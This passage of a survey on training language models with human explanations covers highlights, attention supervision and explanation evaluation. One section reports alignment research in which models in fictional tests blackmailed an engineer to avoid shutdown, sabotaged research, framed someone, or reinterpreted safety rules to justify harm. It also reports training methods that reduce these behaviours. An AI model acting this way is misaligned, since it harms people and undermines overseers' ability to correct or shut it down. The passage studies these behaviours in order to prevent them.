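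Data from people can also improve explanations by this measure. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to tell AI-written texts from human ones. The researchers collected people's decisions, trained a model to simulate them, and used reinforcement learning to adjust a language model's explanations. New readers were right 63.8% of the time with these explanations and 50.2% of the time with the text alone. With five other kinds of explanation, accuracy ranged from 51.2% to 55.2%. Because the method used people's decisions rather than their reasons, the result supports joining the two problems only indirectly.

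People can agree more with an AI without making better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's predictions made more accurate decisions than the AI. The share was about the same among people who saw neutral explanations, but lower among those who saw explanations written to persuade. This was an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that developers should not optimise explanations for how convincing they are.

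### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if all three premises were completely true, the conclusion would not follow. Blood pressure and strokes are different things, and doctors measure them differently, but blood pressure readings help predict strokes. One method can also work for both problems. For example, cutting rationales out of texts has worked for training classifiers and for measuring comprehensiveness.

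When applied to data, the argument needs a fourth premise, which is that people's reasons for a label are unrelated to how models arrive at it. This may be true of a classifier that relies on the reviewer's name, but it is false of a network that uses its estimate of what people would highlight. Researchers would have to check other models case by case.

The premises do support the narrower conclusion that success at one problem is not evidence of success at the other. If a team trains a model on highlights and its accuracy rises, they still have to test whether the model's explanations are faithful and, if they are, whether the reasons are any good.

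### Four motives for joining

**A reason carries more information than a label.** A positive or negative label gives a training algorithm one yes-or-no answer. The reviews that Strout and colleagues used average 32 sentences, and annotators highlighted about eight sentences in each. There are about 10.5 million ways to choose eight sentences out of 32, so a set of highlights could carry as much information as 23 more yes-or-no answers.

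Much of this information may be useless, however. An annotator's choice of sentences depends partly on her habits and on the wording of the instructions, so some of the information reflects these rather than the task. She could also spend the time labelling more reviews, and with enough labels, an algorithm can often find the important sentences without her.

**Human reasons could give a model a vocabulary that people understand.** If a network learns to pick out the kind of sentence that critics cite, it can use such sentences in its explanations. This works only if the network's important concepts have human equivalents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts "alien" if people could not understand them even with help. If a model relied on an alien concept but had to explain itself in annotators' terms, its explanations would be plausible but false.

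They hope that such concepts are rare. The weaker form of their "principle of explanatory optimism" holds that people can understand most of what matters to such a system's behaviour. They present it as a conjecture, without arguing for it, and write that their field may be unable to achieve its aims if it is false. Even if it is true, people might have to learn new concepts from the machine to understand the right explanation, and annotators could not have supplied those concepts in advance.

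A person who sees that a model's reason is wrong needs a way to correct it. Lai, Carton and Tan (2020), in *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, suggest using explanations to criticise the logic behind a model's known mistakes. They knew of no work that did this, although Kulesza and colleagues had built such a system for a simple text classifier five years earlier.

This kind of correction depends on faithful explanations. If the Marsh classifier gave users only plausible but false explanations, they would correct those explanations and leave the rule about Marsh in place.

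People may also be better at correcting some mistakes than others. Lai and colleagues cite an experiment on toxic online comments in which explanations reduced false alarms but increased the number of toxic comments that people missed. This may be because it is easier to reject a phrase the model has wrongly marked as toxic than to find one it has failed to mark.

**People can learn from what models have found.** In *Explainable AI* (2026), Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo call this "learning from the learners". Machine learning now outperforms people at several scientific and engineering tasks, and they hope that explanations will turn its results into human knowledge. In one of their examples, on turbulent flow, an explanation of one model helped train another system. Researchers used SHAP, a method that scores how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output, to identify the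 most important structures in a flow. They then used those structures to set the reward for training a system to control the flow, which worked very well.

But a faithful explanation can teach people something false, because models also learn coincidences in their training data. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, warn that misleading regularities can hinder human learning. The danger is greatest when a model has found something new, because people have little knowledge to check it against. Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can create a false sense of understanding, and call for rigorous validation.

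Even a correct explanation can be harmful if it is too hard to use. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Their program had learned winning strategies as logical rules and translated them into plain language. One rule was to move so that you have two open pairs and your opponent has none, where an open pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. People given short rules that were easy to apply did significantly better on new positions than people who taught themselves. When the rules were too complex or took too many steps to apply, people did significantly worse than the self-taught group.

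### A test for both directions

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a test that applies to explanations from both people and models. A teacher labels some examples and explains each label. A student learns from these and then tries to predict the teacher's labels for new examples. Either the teacher or the student can be a person or a model. They give the example of a graduate school applicant who studies past applications and the admissions committee's decisions. The applicant should get better at predicting later decisions if the committee also explained the past ones.

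The student's score is its simulation accuracy:

A(S, T) = E[1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)}]

Here f_S(x) is the student's output for a new input x, and f_T(x) is the teacher's. The term in braces counts as 1 if the two agree and 0 if they differ, and E is the average over all the new inputs. To find the value of the explanations, researchers train the same kind of student with and without them:

value = A(student with explanations, T) − A(student without explanations, T)

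Suppose the teacher is the Marsh classifier, and two identical students learn from the same 50 reviews and the classifier's outputs. One student also receives highlights on the word "awful" or on Marsh's name. Both then receive ten new reviews without highlights. The student that had highlights agrees with the classifier on nine and the other on seven, so the value of the explanations is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. If one of the ten is a favourable review by Marsh, which the classifier labels negative, a student that correctly answers "positive" is marked wrong, because the score measures agreement with the classifier.

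In the simulatability tests described earlier, the reader sees an explanation when making a prediction. Pruthi and colleagues withhold explanations at that stage because an explanation can give away the answer. For example, a model could highlight the first few words of every review it calls positive and the next few words of every review it calls negative. A reader who noticed this pattern could predict every output without learning anything about films or the model. When Pruthi and colleagues gave students such highlights only during training, the highlights did not reliably help and made some students much worse.

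When the teacher is a human, the test measures learning from explanations. Pruthi and colleagues trained a neural network as the student on film reviews and highlights from Zaidan and colleagues. The highlights raised the student's accuracy at simulating the teacher from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 training reviews, and from 81.1% to 84.0% with 1,200. The smaller gain with more reviews fits the objection that more labels can partly replace explanations.

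When the teacher is a model, the same test compares methods of explaining models. Student models that learned from 1,000 reviews matched the teacher's predictions 91.5% of the time without explanations, 93.9% with highlights based on its attention weights, and 91.3% with highlights from LIME. Yet LIME did best when Pruthi and colleagues scored the same methods for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The tests rank the methods differently, so a developer who relied on only one test could choose the wrong method for the purpose.

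A student can score well on the teacher-student test even if the explanations are not faithful. The teacher in this experiment was right about 93.5% of reviews, so a student could come to agree with it just by getting better at judging reviews. An annotator's highlights might help the student as much as the teacher's do, without describing anything the teacher computed. Scoring students on the reviews the teacher got wrong would reduce this problem.

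A good score also doesn't show that the reasons are sound, since a student that perfectly imitates a biased teacher gets full marks. For the human highlights, however, Pruthi and colleagues treated the dataset's labels as the teacher's outputs, so agreeing with the teacher meant labelling the reviews correctly. The same formula therefore gives a result about the task when the explanations come from people, but mostly about the teacher model when they come from a model.

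Results from machine students may not carry over to people either. Pruthi and colleagues also asked 30 crowd workers to study 40 reviews with a model's outputs and highlights, then predict its outputs on 20 more, half of which the model had got wrong. The workers were right 69% of the time after seeing attention highlights, 68% after LIME and 75% after random highlights. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with ten people in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect. In the 2026 experiment on AI-written text, a language model standing in for the participants was right 76.4% of the time with the unadjusted explanations, while people did little better than chance.

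Developers can also train a model's explanations to score well on this test. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) adjusted the teacher's explanations to make students better at predicting the teacher's outputs. The students improved on both text and images, and the explanations came to resemble those people would give for similar decisions. This resemblance could mean that the teacher was using reasons like ours, or only that such reasons are good for teaching the task.

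## How models learn from reasons, and when it helps

A training algorithm works on numbers, so someone has to decide how it will use a highlighted sentence or a written reason. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) shows that an explanation can serve as a target, an input or a prior.

### Targets, inputs and priors

Training looks for the values of a model's adjustable numbers, θ, that are most probable given the inputs X and their labels Y:

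p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) × p(θ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well a model with the numbers θ predicts the labels. The second factor, the prior, measures how probable those numbers were before the algorithm used any labels. An explanation can be part of Y, part of X or a change to p(θ).

An explanation is a target if the model has to produce it. In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence is about a baby who decides to play with a guitar and the second is "A blonde baby". The label is "neutral", and the annotator's explanation is "Not all babies are blonde". Researchers train the model to output both the label and the explanation, hoping that learning to write the explanation will make it better at choosing the label. Hase and Bansal cite four studies that tried this with written explanations, none of which found an improvement in accuracy.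 They find it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on how well it does the task.

An explanation is an input if the model reads it before answering. The model can't read the remark about blonde babies along with the pair it explains, because the remark gives away the label, and nobody will have written explanations for new pairs. Hase and Bansal therefore had their model look up explanations that people had written for other examples:

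p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, e) × p(e | x)

Here x is the new text, y is a possible label, and the sum covers the few explanations e that a search component rates as most relevant. The factor p(e | x) is that rating, and p(y | x, e) is the probability the classifier assigns to the label given both texts. In one of their illustrations, someone asks how long the trip from Addis Ababa to Dessie takes. The explanation is that the cities are 400 km apart by road and a car might average 50 km/h. A model that retrieved this could assume the same speed for a different journey.

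An explanation acts as a prior if it changes which models the algorithm favours. For example, if an annotator highlights "awful" in a negative review, the algorithm can favour models in which that word lowers the score. This requires an "interpretation", a rule for turning explanations into preferences among models. The annotator doesn't normally supply this rule, so the researchers have to choose it or have the model learn it.

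The same information can often play more than one role. Suppose a student is fitting a straight line through the origin and a teacher wants the line to have a particular slope. The teacher can add a data point with the right value or change the student's prior, and the student will fit the same line either way.

Some written explanations can also produce new labels. In a dataset about relations between people, an annotator explained the label "spouse" by writing that "s husband" occurs between the two names and that they are at most five words apart. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, describe programs that translate such sentences into code and run it on unlabelled texts. The resulting labels are unreliable but take little effort to produce. Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no studies that compared different ways of using explanations.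 In one exception, Pruthi and colleagues found that highlights worked slightly better as a prior on attention than as targets.

### Zaidan's contrast documents

Zaidan and colleagues used highlights as a prior. Their classifier has a list of word weights, w, and scores a review by adding up the weights of the words it contains. A positive score means a positive review. For each training review x, they made several copies, each with one highlighted passage deleted. If v is one of these copies, and y is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, training aims for:

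y × (w · x) ≥ 1

y × (w · x − w · v) ≥ μ

The first line is the usual requirement that the review's score be on the correct side of zero by some margin. The second requires the classifier to be more confident about the full review than about the copy, by at least μ.

Suppose the review of the drug comedy scores −1.2, and −0.9 without the sentence about the failed payoffs. The difference is −0.3, which becomes 0.3 when multiplied by −1, so the review meets the second requirement if μ is 0.2. If the classifier had relied only on plot words, deleting the sentence would have left the score at −1.2, and training would then have lowered the weights of words in the highlighted sentence.

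No set of weights may satisfy every requirement, so training allows violations at a price. It minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ + C′ Σ ξ′

where each ξ is the amount by which a review misses the first requirement, and each ξ′ is the corresponding shortfall for a copy. The first term keeps the weights small. The researchers set C′ higher if they want the algorithm to take the highlights more seriously.

Dividing the second requirement by μ gives it the same form as the first, with (x − v)/μ in place of x. Since x − v contains only the words that disappeared with the deleted passage, the algorithm can treat each highlight as a short extra review made up of those words. Standard software can then handle the prior as additional training data.

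Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on parts of the reviews. A classifier given only the highlighted passages did worse than one given only the remaining text, and both did worse than one given whole reviews. The highlights helped by directing the algorithm to certain parts of a review, but they couldn't replace the full text.

Highlighting takes time that annotators could spend labelling more reviews. For three of the four annotators timed, labelling and highlighting a review took about twice as long as labelling alone. For the fourth, it took more than four times as long. In the table, one unit is the time needed to label one review, and labelling and highlighting a review is assumed to take two units.

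| Reviews labelled | Reviews also highlighted | Time in units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 | 88.5% |
| 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 89.2% |
| 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 | 91.7% |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 92.2% |

With 1,600 units of time, adding highlights raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points more than labelling extra reviews did, a difference of fewer than two of the 200 test reviews. So the experiment does not show that an hour of highlighting improves accuracy more than an hour of labelling. Highlights look more useful once a project has many labels, because adding more reviews was improving accuracy less and less, while adding highlights still raised it. Highlighting half the reviews gave most of the benefit.

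### Supervising attention

Most neural networks have no single weight for "awful" that a highlight could push down. The most common way to train them on highlights, according to Hartmann and Sonntag, is to add a second term to the quantity that training minimises, called the loss:

loss = task loss + Σ distance(aᵢ, âᵢ)

The task loss is high when the model predicts the wrong label. For each word i, aᵢ is 1 if a person highlighted it and 0 otherwise, and âᵢ is the importance the model assigns to it, often its attention weight. A variant penalises a model for relying on words that people marked as irrelevant.

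Kamp and colleagues measure the distance with cross-entropy, which is −ln(âᵢ) for a highlighted word and −ln(1 − âᵢ) for any other. A highlighted word with an attention weight of 0.05 adds about 3.0 to the loss, and one with a weight of 0.5 adds about 0.7. Training can therefore reduce the loss by moving attention to the highlighted words.

This may not make the network use those words. Jain and Wallace showed that a network's attention can sometimes change a great deal while its output stays almost the same, so a network could satisfy the second term without changing how it chooses labels. Zaidan's method avoids this problem because its second requirement applies to the classifier's score.

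Kamp and colleagues tested attention supervision on six datasets covering argument detection, film reviews, hate speech, natural language inference and two tasks based on grammar and names. Some datasets had several versions, making 14 tasks in all. They trained four fairly small language models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) three times on each task, with and without the highlights.

On average, highlights improved the results in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, about as many as we would expect if they had no effect. By the researchers' estimate, the improvement was consistent across training runs in only ten of these, five of them with BERT. The largest gain they discuss came when BERT was detecting arguments about topics missing from its training data. Its score rose by 14% of its original value, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Models for this task tend to learn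 the vocabulary of particular topics, and the highlights may have directed BERT to words that indicate an argument on any topic. The other three models showed no such gain on new topics.

It would be useful to know in advance which highlights are worth training on. Kamp and colleagues expected the best ones to be those that alone let a model predict the label, as measured by sufficiency. BERT's results across the datasets tended to support this, but with only six data points the correlation was not significant, and the other models showed little or no correlation.

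BERT and GPT-Neo were more likely to classify a text correctly when their confidence in the correct label fell further on seeing only the highlights, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Part of this may be arithmetic, because a model that classifies the full text correctly starts with high confidence in the correct label, so its confidence has more room to fall.

Several people had highlighted words in each text in the hate speech dataset. Training on every word that any of them had marked mostly worked better than training only on the words they had all marked, so agreement among annotators wasn't a good guide to which words to use either.

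### A task on which explanations had to help

To find out when explanations help, Hase and Bansal instead invented a task in which they could control what the explanations contained. Each example is a list of 20 numbers, and the label depends on which of two numbers occurs more often. One list begins 962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40, and its label is 1 because it contains more 80s than 40s. Its explanation, "962, 80, 40, 17, 27", means that in any list starting with 962, the model should compare 80s with 40s if the second number is 1, and 17s with 27s if it is 2.

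The task had 500 such starting numbers, each with its own explanation and ten training examples, for 5,000 examples in total. Without explanations, RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, got less than 65% of new lists right, where guessing would get 50%. When it could look up explanations from the training data, it got more than 95% right. Training on ten times as many examples without explanations raised its accuracy only to 87%.

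The same method produced no significant improvement on three real datasets: e-SNLI and two collections of sentences labelled with the relation between two people or things. With all of e-SNLI's training data, accuracy was 91.4% with explanations and 91.1% without. On one of the relation datasets, raising the number of labelled examples from 5,000 to 10,000 significantly improved accuracy, by 1.3 points. The relation datasets were a weak test because they had only 203 and 169 explanations for thousands of examples, but e-SNLI had one for every training pair.

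From the invented task, Hase and Bansal infer six conditions for this method to work:

- The explanation must help the model work out something relevant that it can't work out as well from the text alone.
- The text must have a feature that makes the right explanation easy to find. When they removed the starting number from the lists, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.
- An explanation of one example must be useful for others.
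- The classifier must be able to learn what the explanations mean.
- The classifier must already be fairly good before the search component starts training.
- The search component must already be fairly good before the classifier starts training.

They think at least one condition fails for the real datasets but do not know which. For "Not all babies are blonde", the first and third conditions look doubtful. A language model has probably already learned that babies have different hair colours, and the remark is little help with a pair about dogs on a race track.

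Another experiment shows how easily the fourth condition can fail. The hint consisted of only the two numbers that the network had to compare. A person would take this as an instruction to count them, but the network got about 75% right, a score it could have reached without the hint. The hint was added as two more numbers at the end of a list, and nothing marked them as special.

Hase and Bansal expected two opposing trends as language models improved. Models would need fewer explanations because they would already contain more knowledge, but they would also become better at interpreting explanations.

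### Reasons for good conduct

Researchers now also use reasons to teach language models how to behave. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude models and other companies' models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained its models to stop doing this. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Three tests gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases.

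The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a temptation much like those in the tests and did not give in. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%.

They then generated new examples with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception and be open about uncertainty. They deleted the instruction before training, so that the model would learn to respond this way without it. The new responses contained more discussion of ethics and values, and training on them cut misbehaviour to about 3%. The results were similar when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 examples in each dataset, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

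Training on scenarios that resemble a test can improve the score without changing how the model behaves elsewhere. So Kutasov and colleagues also made a dataset in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks how much of the network to let automated defences affect without human approval. The assistant refuses to name a figure. It explains that the people who run the grid should take part in the decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

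This dataset had only 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), but it cut misbehaviour to about 1%. Training on test-like scenarios took about 85 million tokens to get the same result. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

Claude wrote the advice dataset in several steps. It drafted a user's question based on part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and then revised the question. Next, it wrote an answer, following an instruction to respect the constitution. Finally, it reread the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it more closely. Skipping the question revision made little difference, with misbehaviour at 2%, but skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%.

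The "reasoning" in these datasets is the explanation the assistant gives the user, because the researchers turned off the separate chain of thought. The results show that such explanations can change what a model does, but not that they accurately describe how it decides.

### Same examples, different reasons

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) varied the reasons while keeping the examples the same. A Model Spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave, like Anthropic's constitution. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of ordinary text, and fine-tuning, in which it learns from examples of good responses. During midtraining, the models learned from artificial documents that discussed a Model Spec and the reasons behind it.

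In the simplest experiment, two Model Specs recommended the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec justified these preferences by the value of affordable, accessible things, and the other by a liking for American culture. Researchers midtrained two copies of the same language model, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

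The two models generalised differently. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the fine-tuning examples were identical, only the midtraining can explain the difference. Models given the midtraining without the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so the examples contributed too.

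In Hase and Bansal's terms, the documents are targets during midtraining, because the model learns to predict their words. They then act as a prior for fine-tuning. The cheese examples fit both values equally well, so the prior determines which value the model adopts.

The method also worked in tests like Anthropic's, in which a model acting as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced. Midtraining and fine-tuning together cut harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning alone, even on examples with written reasoning, cut it only to 48% and 14%. With much more data, though, fine-tuning on such examples worked about as well as the combination for the second model.

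### Where the effect is weaker

Later training can override what a model learned from reasons. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They midtrained one model on documents about a dispatcher who follows a charter that gives each voyage to a qualified crew that has had little work recently. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the charter's choice was later not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, favoured a cheaper crew over the charter's choice, it followed the charter 13% of the time. The model's answers in conversation still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

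This makes sense if midtraining works as a prior. When all the examples fit both motives, the prior determines which one the model learns. But the 164 conflicting examples are evidence against the charter, and no examples offset them. In practice, developers can't easily guarantee that a large training set contains no such examples.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the midtraining documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. One model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without documents about the charter. For another model the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank in both models when general descriptions of the same length replaced the documents that worked through cases under those two rules. The researchers trained most versions only once and acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods.

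OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a more negative result. The researchers midtrained a model on 230,000 documents that described AIs behaving well and explained why they had rejected the alternative. They then trained it to solve math and coding problems. In most conversational tests, it behaved about as well as a model trained on documents about AIs behaving badly. OpenAI used no safety training after midtraining, so the model had no examples of good conduct for the documents to help it interpret. Li and colleagues provided such examples, and also found that midtraining alone did much less than midtraining combined with them.

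Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, though that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. Together, these results suggest that teaching reasons works best when later training supports them.

### Are these human explanations?

Zaidan's annotator read and highlighted each review herself, whereas Claude wrote the millions of words of ethical advice on which it was trained. It wrote the situations, the answers and the reasons, using a constitution that people had written.

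Explanation-based learning divided the work similarly in the 1980s, when people wrote the domain theory and the program built explanations from it. The main difference is that those explanations were proofs, so they were correct if the theory was, whereas Claude's explanations may not follow from the constitution even if another model approves them.

This is still learning from explanations, since reasons guide the training, but people supply general principles instead of explaining individual labels. The principles may also account for only part of the result, because Claude had already learned a lot about ethics from human writing, and some of its reasons probably came from there.

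Having a model write the explanations removes most of the cost of annotation, but the trained model can still pick up the writer's habits. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) describes training Gemini 3 Flash on conversations written by another Gemini model. In an early version, many of the examples showed an assistant asking for clarification when a question was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model learned to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". A model trained on human explanations can similarly learn the quirks of a few prolific annotators, though here one model may have written the whole dataset.

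### Reasons or better-written examples?

The fall from 15% to 3% in Anthropic's experiment does not by itself show that reasons made the difference. Kutasov and colleagues print an extract from each dataset. In the one written without extra instructions, an assistant that assesses damaged boats already gives a brief ethical reason for refusing to sabotage a competitor: doing so "would compromise my integrity". In the other, the assistant discusses its duties at more length, but it also decides to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. The second dataset may therefore have taught better conduct as well as better reasons.

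The final rewrite of the advice dataset raises the same difficulty, because it could have improved the advice, the reasons and the writing all at once. The first answers probably contained reasons too, since Claude wrote them under an instruction to follow the constitution, yet training on them left misbehaviour at 19%. Google DeepMind also found that having a model criticise and rewrite its drafts seemed to be the most important step in producing good training data, but did not test each step separately.

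Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reasons. They wrote three Model Specs based on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added more detailed rules to match the length of the version with reasons. They used the same amount of training text for each.

Adding either reasons or extra rules to the five rules reduced harmful behaviour, so much of the benefit may come from describing good behaviour in more detail, whether or not the description includes reasons. But reasons were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. One model did this in 20% of cases with the five rules alone, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the reasons. For the other model, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Reasons might help here because explaining what a rule is for makes it harder to misuse. For example, a model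 could use a rule about protecting a company's interests to justify blackmailing an employee, but this is harder if the rule's purpose is explained.

Even this comparison does not fully separate the effect of reasons from the effect of the training text's quality, because a spec that includes reasons may also make it easier to write good examples. A stricter test would take one set of finished answers and replace the reasons in half of them with neutral details of the same length, leaving the advice unchanged.

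## Whether human reasons improve a model's explanations

Most experiments on learning from reasons measure what a model does after training, such as how many film reviews it labels correctly or how often it tries to blackmail someone. In 2019, Strout and colleagues tested whether people's reasons also improve the explanations a model gives.

### The 2019 experiment

Two networks were trained on 1,800 of the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had used, with another 200 kept for testing. The networks differ only in how they learn their sentence weights. The highlight-trained network learns them from people's highlights, while the label-only network scores how well each sentence matches a vector learned from the labels alone.

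Of the 200 test reviews, the highlight-trained network labelled 90% correctly and the label-only network 88.5%. The difference is three reviews, which could easily be chance. Accuracy also varied between training runs, and Strout and colleagues kept the best of several runs for each network, so another set of runs might have ranked the two differently.

The test of explanations gave a much clearer result. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site saw two copies of a review and its label. One copy highlighted the top three sentences from the highlight-trained network, and the other highlighted the top three from the label-only network. The workers chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or answered "equal". Strout and colleagues discarded answers from anyone who failed a control question, and counted a result only when at least two of the remaining workers agreed.

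The comparison used the 166 reviews that both networks had labelled correctly. Workers preferred the highlight-trained network's sentences for roughly 72 reviews (43.47%) and the label-only network's for 34 (20.48%), and rated the two equal for 60 (36.14%). If the workers had no real preference, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand experiments.

However, in a second comparison, workers preferred the label-only network's sentences to three random sentences for 57% of the reviews, and preferred the random ones for 16%.

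The two networks ranked the same sentence first in only 18.6% of reviews, and in about a third of reviews their top three had no sentence in common. In a positive review of a drama about New York society, the label-only network's top sentence was about the social limits on one character, while the highlight-trained network's was "the performances are absolutely breathtaking".

### What the judges were rating

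The workers had a review and a label, and they decided which sentences supported the label better. They didn't need to know that a model existed. If Strout and colleagues had secretly swapped the highlights, so that each network was credited with the other's sentences, the workers would have made the same choices, even though the highlights would no longer have shown what each network weighted most. Their ratings therefore measure how well the sentences justify the label, not the faithfulness of the highlights to the network.

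The highlight-trained network also had an advantage, because it was trained to find sentences that annotators thought supported a label, and the workers judged its sentences by nearly the same standard. Their preference still shows that it could find such sentences in reviews it had never seen, which is a real achievement.

Strout and colleagues mostly word their conclusion to fit this evidence, claiming better explanations "as evaluated by human judges". They reject scoring a model by its overlap with human highlights, because a machine's explanation may differ from a person's and still "provide good justification for a decision". But they also say the experiment measures how useful the explanations are for understanding a model's decision, although no worker had to show that they understood a model.

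The design of both networks provides some assurance about faithfulness. A sentence with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the review vector, although a large weight does not show that a sentence influenced the label. Measuring the comprehensiveness of each network's three sentences would have been a more direct test.

### Defending a wrong answer

The workers rated only correct predictions, although users may need explanations most when a model is wrong. On reviews that both networks misclassified, the highlight-trained network tended to highlight evidence for the wrong label, while the other more often highlighted evidence against it. Strout and colleagues report that one network made 20 errors and the other 23, and that 34 reviews had at least one error, so this observation can rest on only nine reviews.

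The observation led them to ask whether an explanation should give the best support for a decision or cast doubt on it. The answer depends on who will use the explanation. If a network labels a rave review negative, a user who sees three sentences of praise highlighted will notice that something is wrong, but a user who sees only the review's one complaint may accept the label.

A developer may learn more from the complaint if it misled the network, whereas the highlighted praise would leave the error unexplained.

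The workers' instructions could not have settled this. If the workers had judged the nine misclassified reviews by which sentences best supported the network's label, they would have favored the network whose sentences better supported a wrong label.

### Highlights or more reports?

A much larger study found a smaller benefit. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, trained models to identify from pathology reports which of 69 body sites a cancer had started in. The human rationales were highlights made by specialists who check an automatic coding system for US cancer registries. When a specialist disagrees with the system's diagnosis, she enters the correct one and marks the words in the report that support it. Reports averaged nearly 600 words, and highlights averaged 14.

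Metzner and colleagues turned each highlight into a short training document with its own label. In early tests, this had worked better than using the highlights to supervise attention. Adding 96,679 highlights to 87,252 full reports raised one model's accuracy from 0.885 to 0.888, which is within the margin of error. Adding 96,679 more reports instead raised it to 0.903. On the 22,012 test reports, the highlights produced about 66 more correct answers and the extra reports about 400. A second, more elaborate model's accuracy rose from 0.900 to 0.904 with the highlights and to 0.908 with the extra reports.

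The comparison doesn't equalise effort, because someone has to read and label each new report, which contains about forty times as much text as a highlight. Metzner and colleagues still recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal. They also think annotators get the most from their effort by labelling and highlighting a report at the same time.

Metzner and colleagues measured explanations by checking how many of the specialists' words were among those the second model attended to most. This coverage was highest after training on reports and highlights together. Training on additional reports did about as well for one of the model's two attention mechanisms and somewhat worse for the other. They call the advantage of highlights slight, and it is an advantage in plausibility, since coverage measures agreement with the specialists.

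Another of their experiments suggests why the highlights added so little. They cut the specialists' highlighted words from the training reports and trained the second model on the remaining text. Its accuracy on complete test reports was 0.900, the same as after training on complete reports, so the remaining text evidently contains plenty of clues to the site of the cancer. When they trained the model on the highlights alone, accuracy was only 0.780. A highlight can therefore be an excellent reason for a diagnosis but only a small part of what a model could learn from the report.

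### Attention that matches human highlights

Other researchers use highlights to change the explanation itself, by penalising a model during training when its attention differs from what people marked. Two studies from 2025 did this, but only one tested faithfulness.

Nguyen and colleagues found that supervising attention with human highlights made the model's explanations more plausible on restaurant reviews, social media posts and e-SNLI. Classification performance did not fall on the first two datasets but did on e-SNLI, which they attribute to the instructions its annotators had received. For example, annotators didn't highlight words that appeared in both sentences, although a model may need those words to compare the sentences.

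They also tried replacing the human highlights with a simple rule that favoured nouns, verbs and adjectives, which made up 73% of the words people had highlighted in e-SNLI. The rule made attention more plausible on the restaurant reviews and e-SNLI, and in some versions of the restaurant test it worked better than the highlights. A rule about parts of speech contains no information about how a model reaches its answer, so a gain in plausibility may not mean that attention explains the model any better.

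The second study measured both properties. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained the language model BERT to sort posts into normal, offensive and hate speech. They supervised one of BERT's many attention "heads", each of which computes its own set of attention weights, and used that head's weights as the explanation.

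| Measure | Ordinary BERT | BERT with supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| Overlap with human highlights (higher is better) | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | −0.013 |

Plausibility quadrupled, while one measure of faithfulness improved and the other got slightly worse. The words that the supervised head picked out were enough for a confident prediction, but deleting them affected the prediction slightly less than deleting the words that ordinary BERT's attention picked out. Eilertsen and colleagues describe their explanations as more faithful, but only the sufficiency score supports this.

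Their results on Portuguese posts are less favourable. Comprehensiveness was 0.454 with supervised attention, compared with 0.909 when LIME explained a classifier built on the same language model. LIME may have an advantage on this measure, as noted earlier, but the gap is still large.

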